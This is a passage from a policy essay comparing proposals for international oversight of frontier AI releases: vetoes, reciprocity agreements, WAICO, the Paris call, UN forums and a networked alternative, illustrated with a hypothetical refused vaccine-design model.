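In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed an industry-funded American body for frontier AI under the "ultimate veto" of a federal agency. Google hopes other governments will sign reciprocity agreements, so that models verified by the American body automatically count as verified in their countries. It says these agreements could allow the body to set the global benchmark for safe AI.

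A reciprocity agreement would need no international organization, and smaller countries would not have to find their own engineers. Foreign governments relied on the FAA for similar reasons. They could stop relying on its judgment after the 737 MAX crashes partly because they had kept the power to ground aircraft. A country that signs a reciprocity agreement should therefore keep the right to suspend a certificate in an emergency. It should also ask for the evidence behind the certificate, because Google wants companies' final audit reports to go to the American body in confidence.

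Google's proposal covers what happens when a model passes. If the American body refused a model, a foreign government could retest it and reach a different conclusion, but the developer would still be an American company subject to American law.

| Proposal | Builds or oversees | Day-to-day operator | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Builds, and licenses others | Companies under contract | The United States, or any four founders if the founders' test applies |
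| Open Global Investment | Builds | Companies with investors worldwide | The company or its host government |
| GAITO | Oversees | Working groups of a multistakeholder body | Member states, by cutting off access; the veto covers only basic standards |
| Google's reciprocity plan | Oversees | A private American body | That body or the US agency above it |

### A refused model under three kinds of veto

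Suppose a private international institute tests every frontier model before release. An American company submits one that is unusually good at designing vaccines. The institute blocks its release because the model could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Kenya, a member of the institute but not one of its nine founders, is fighting an outbreak and wants the model released.

A veto here would cancel the institute's refusal, so the result would depend on the rules for a model that it has neither cleared nor refused.

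| Who holds the veto | If release requires clearance | If release is allowed unless the institute refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | The model stays off the market | Kenya must persuade Washington to cancel the refusal |
| The founders, if six of nine agree | The model stays off the market | Kenya must persuade six founders |
| Every member separately | The model stays off the market | Kenya can cancel the refusal itself |

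If models need approval, a veto doesn't help Kenya, whoever holds it, because cancelling a refusal doesn't approve the model. Someone would need the power to order the institute to approve it, which is much closer to amendment power than to a veto.

If models can be sold unless the institute refuses them, a veto for every member gives Kenya what it wants. It would also let any member that cared little about the danger cancel a refusal, and a new virus would not stay within that member's borders. If models instead need the institute's clearance before release, a veto for every member would let Kenya keep a model it fears from the whole world, even after the institute had cleared it. Separate vetoes therefore give control to the least cautious member when release is the default, and to the most cautious member when clearance is required.

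A veto that needs six founders avoids both extremes, but Kenya has no vote. The founders might be richer countries that the outbreak has not reached. They would bear some of the risk from a dangerous virus but get little benefit from a vaccine, so they could reasonably vote no in their own interest and leave Kenya worse off.

The United States would also have a power not found in the institute's rules. Even if every other member wanted the model released, the United States could use export controls to stop an American company from supplying it to Kenya, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Giving more countries vetoes would change little in such a case unless the United States also agreed to limit its export controls.

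None of the four proposals would help Kenya much either. Under MacAskill's plan, a board seat requires more than 1 percent of the shares, and Kenya would get about 0.06 percent if nearly every country qualified for the reserved 10 percent. Under Bostrom's, Kenya could buy shares in the company and argue as an investor. Under GAITO, it could help write the standard but not necessarily reopen the decision. Google's reciprocity agreements cover only models that pass.

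Kenya might do better with a right of appeal and an option short of full release. A different group of testers could review the refusal and hear evidence about the outbreak from Kenya's health officials. The institute might then let a few supervised laboratories use the model for vaccine work. Kenya would get a hearing, but no single government would have the power to put a dangerous model on the open market.

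### What governments had created by December 2026

None of these bodies exists. The closest equivalent to a new global AI institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be headquartered.

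La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement, that the number of founding countries has risen to 38, and that China will run the organization in the meantime. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

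WAICO's announced work is to share technology and experience, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and training. Nothing announced so far gives it the power to test a model or stop its release. China therefore has no reported veto over important AI decisions through WAICO, but as host and temporary manager it can influence what the organization works on. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the organization could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. The article also notes that no G7 or EU country was among the 29 original signatories.

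In an article before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The site reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. The two governments had also announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September. The dialogue lets them discuss dangers, but it creates no operator and gives neither government a veto over the other's models.

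In November, France led a declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit lists six countries that backed it (Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also names Japan. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare.

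Companies can sign the Paris call alongside states, much as Bayer wanted. But it is voluntary, and the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. If a signatory refused to shut down a failing system, the others could complain publicly, but the declaration gives them no power to act.

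Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The National reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would explain his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. Britain cannot match the United States or China in computing power or the number of developers, so its coalition would need to offer companies something else, such as access to several large markets through one set of tests.

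The United Nations has the widest membership. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies and civil society. The Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more meeting, in May 2027. A UN panel of 40 scientists reported to the Geneva meeting, but its chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicizing the evidence.

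As of December 2026, no international body could stop the release of a frontier model. That power remained with developers and national governments.

### Whose decisions people are likely to accept

Opinion surveys about existing international organizations give some idea of how people might judge a new one. In *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared the views of ordinary citizens and people in leading positions in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The leaders generally had more confidence in international organizations such as the United Nations and the World Bank. People who trusted their own country's political institutions tended to have more confidence in international ones.

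The officials and executives who would negotiate an AI body may therefore overestimate how readily the public would accept it. The link with trust in national governments also suggests that giving people's own governments a role could make the body more acceptable, at least where people trust those governments. A veto held by another country's government might not have the same effect.

The study did not ask people to choose between a state-led body, a private one and a mixture of the two. The nearest evidence on multistakeholder bodies is the confidence that ICANN's own participants expressed. But an AI institute should not count on similar support, because it would decide how much danger the public must accept, which ICANN does not do.

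More than 1,500 written submissions on AI governance preceded the Geneva meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from people and organizations that chose to write, so they are not a representative sample. But they suggest that governments with vetoes might press an institute to release useful models, and that many researchers and campaigners would object.

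### Why one host state might keep a veto

The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent, according to the UN panel. An overseer without the United States could do little about most frontier models. MacAskill gives the United States 52 percent of the votes mainly for this reason.

Even so, the United States might not insist on a complete veto. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that it chose to share Intelsat before other countries had put substantial pressure on it. They think the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands, for example, might hold only 2 percent of the votes in MacAskill's project, but it could threaten to withhold the machines that manufacturers need to make advanced chips. He suggests that the allies form a coalition before negotiating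 with Washington so they can use such threats together.

Security is another reason to give one state more control. Bostrom doubts that an organization with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its research secret, and the English-speaking founders in MacAskill's plan already share intelligence. But this mainly justifies limiting who handles a model and sees the most dangerous test results. Other governments could vote after reading a summary, without receiving the weights or instructions for making a virus.

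Enforcement is probably the strongest reason for a government veto. A private institute cannot search a data centre or stop an export, while the government of the country where a developer operates can do both. If that government disagrees with the institute's decision, it may not enforce it. If the formal rules ignored this, other members would have less control than they had on paper.

The host can enforce decisions only where it has jurisdiction. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Demis Hassabis wants his American standards body to cover every frontier model but does not explain how it would make Chinese developers submit theirs. The body could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but that might not matter to a developer that sells mainly in Asia, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* finds no other incentive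 in his plan for foreign companies to take part.

### What a single veto could cost

As with the root zone, most people affected could not vote for the government that held the veto. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). MacAskill's founding group is also a handful of countries, so even with a real check on American power, it would address only part of this objection.

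The host might also use its veto for domestic reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that American pressure delayed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, which seemed to surprise countries that rely on US technology. The European Union then held talks with the US government about access to models. Foreign users had lost access for reasons their own governments had not helped to decide and could not easily check.

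A host government is also a customer of AI companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, a memorandum that President Trump signed in June orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI products. An official who could both enforce this policy and veto releases could pressure a company in a commercial dispute while citing safety. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to an outside body would make this harder, although governments often keep security reasons secret.

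Excluded countries can also form a rival body. The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat in 1971. It stayed small, but the Soviet Union was well behind in communications satellites. A Chinese AI body could become a more serious rival, because China has developers close to the frontier and releases models that anyone can download. If American and Chinese bodies each recognized only their own tests, a developer might choose the body with the easier test, and neither body could be sure of learning about a danger that the other had found.

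### A network in place of one body

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue against giving the work to a single body. They think AI changes too quickly and raises too many different issues for any one organization to handle. In their network, safety institutes, standards organizations, the UN, regional groups and informal coalitions would each do part of the work and share what they learned.

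Kerry and colleagues compare this to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. If political disputes stalled the UN, for example, a group of safety institutes could continue testing. Several bodies could try different methods, and others could copy the ones that worked. Close allies could cooperate on security while a wider group worked on access for poorer countries. Kerry and colleagues accept that some efforts would duplicate each other, but see that partly as an advantage because it allows natural experiments.

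A network of institutes has no central veto for one government to capture. Kenya could take its refused vaccine model to another institute for a second opinion. But a developer with a dangerous model could do the same, as with California's competing verifiers. A warning from one institute would not stop a release elsewhere. Duplicate tests help find mistakes, but they alone cannot settle what happens when two competent institutes disagree about a model that could harm people everywhere.

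Governments could reduce this problem without creating a single international regulator. They could require institutes to tell each other about every refusal and the reasons for it. They could also agree to hold a model back for a fixed period while a second institute checks a finding of catastrophic risk. Each government would still make its own decision afterwards. The delay would be short enough for Kenya to challenge a mistaken refusal, but it would work only if the countries where the developers are based agreed to enforce it.
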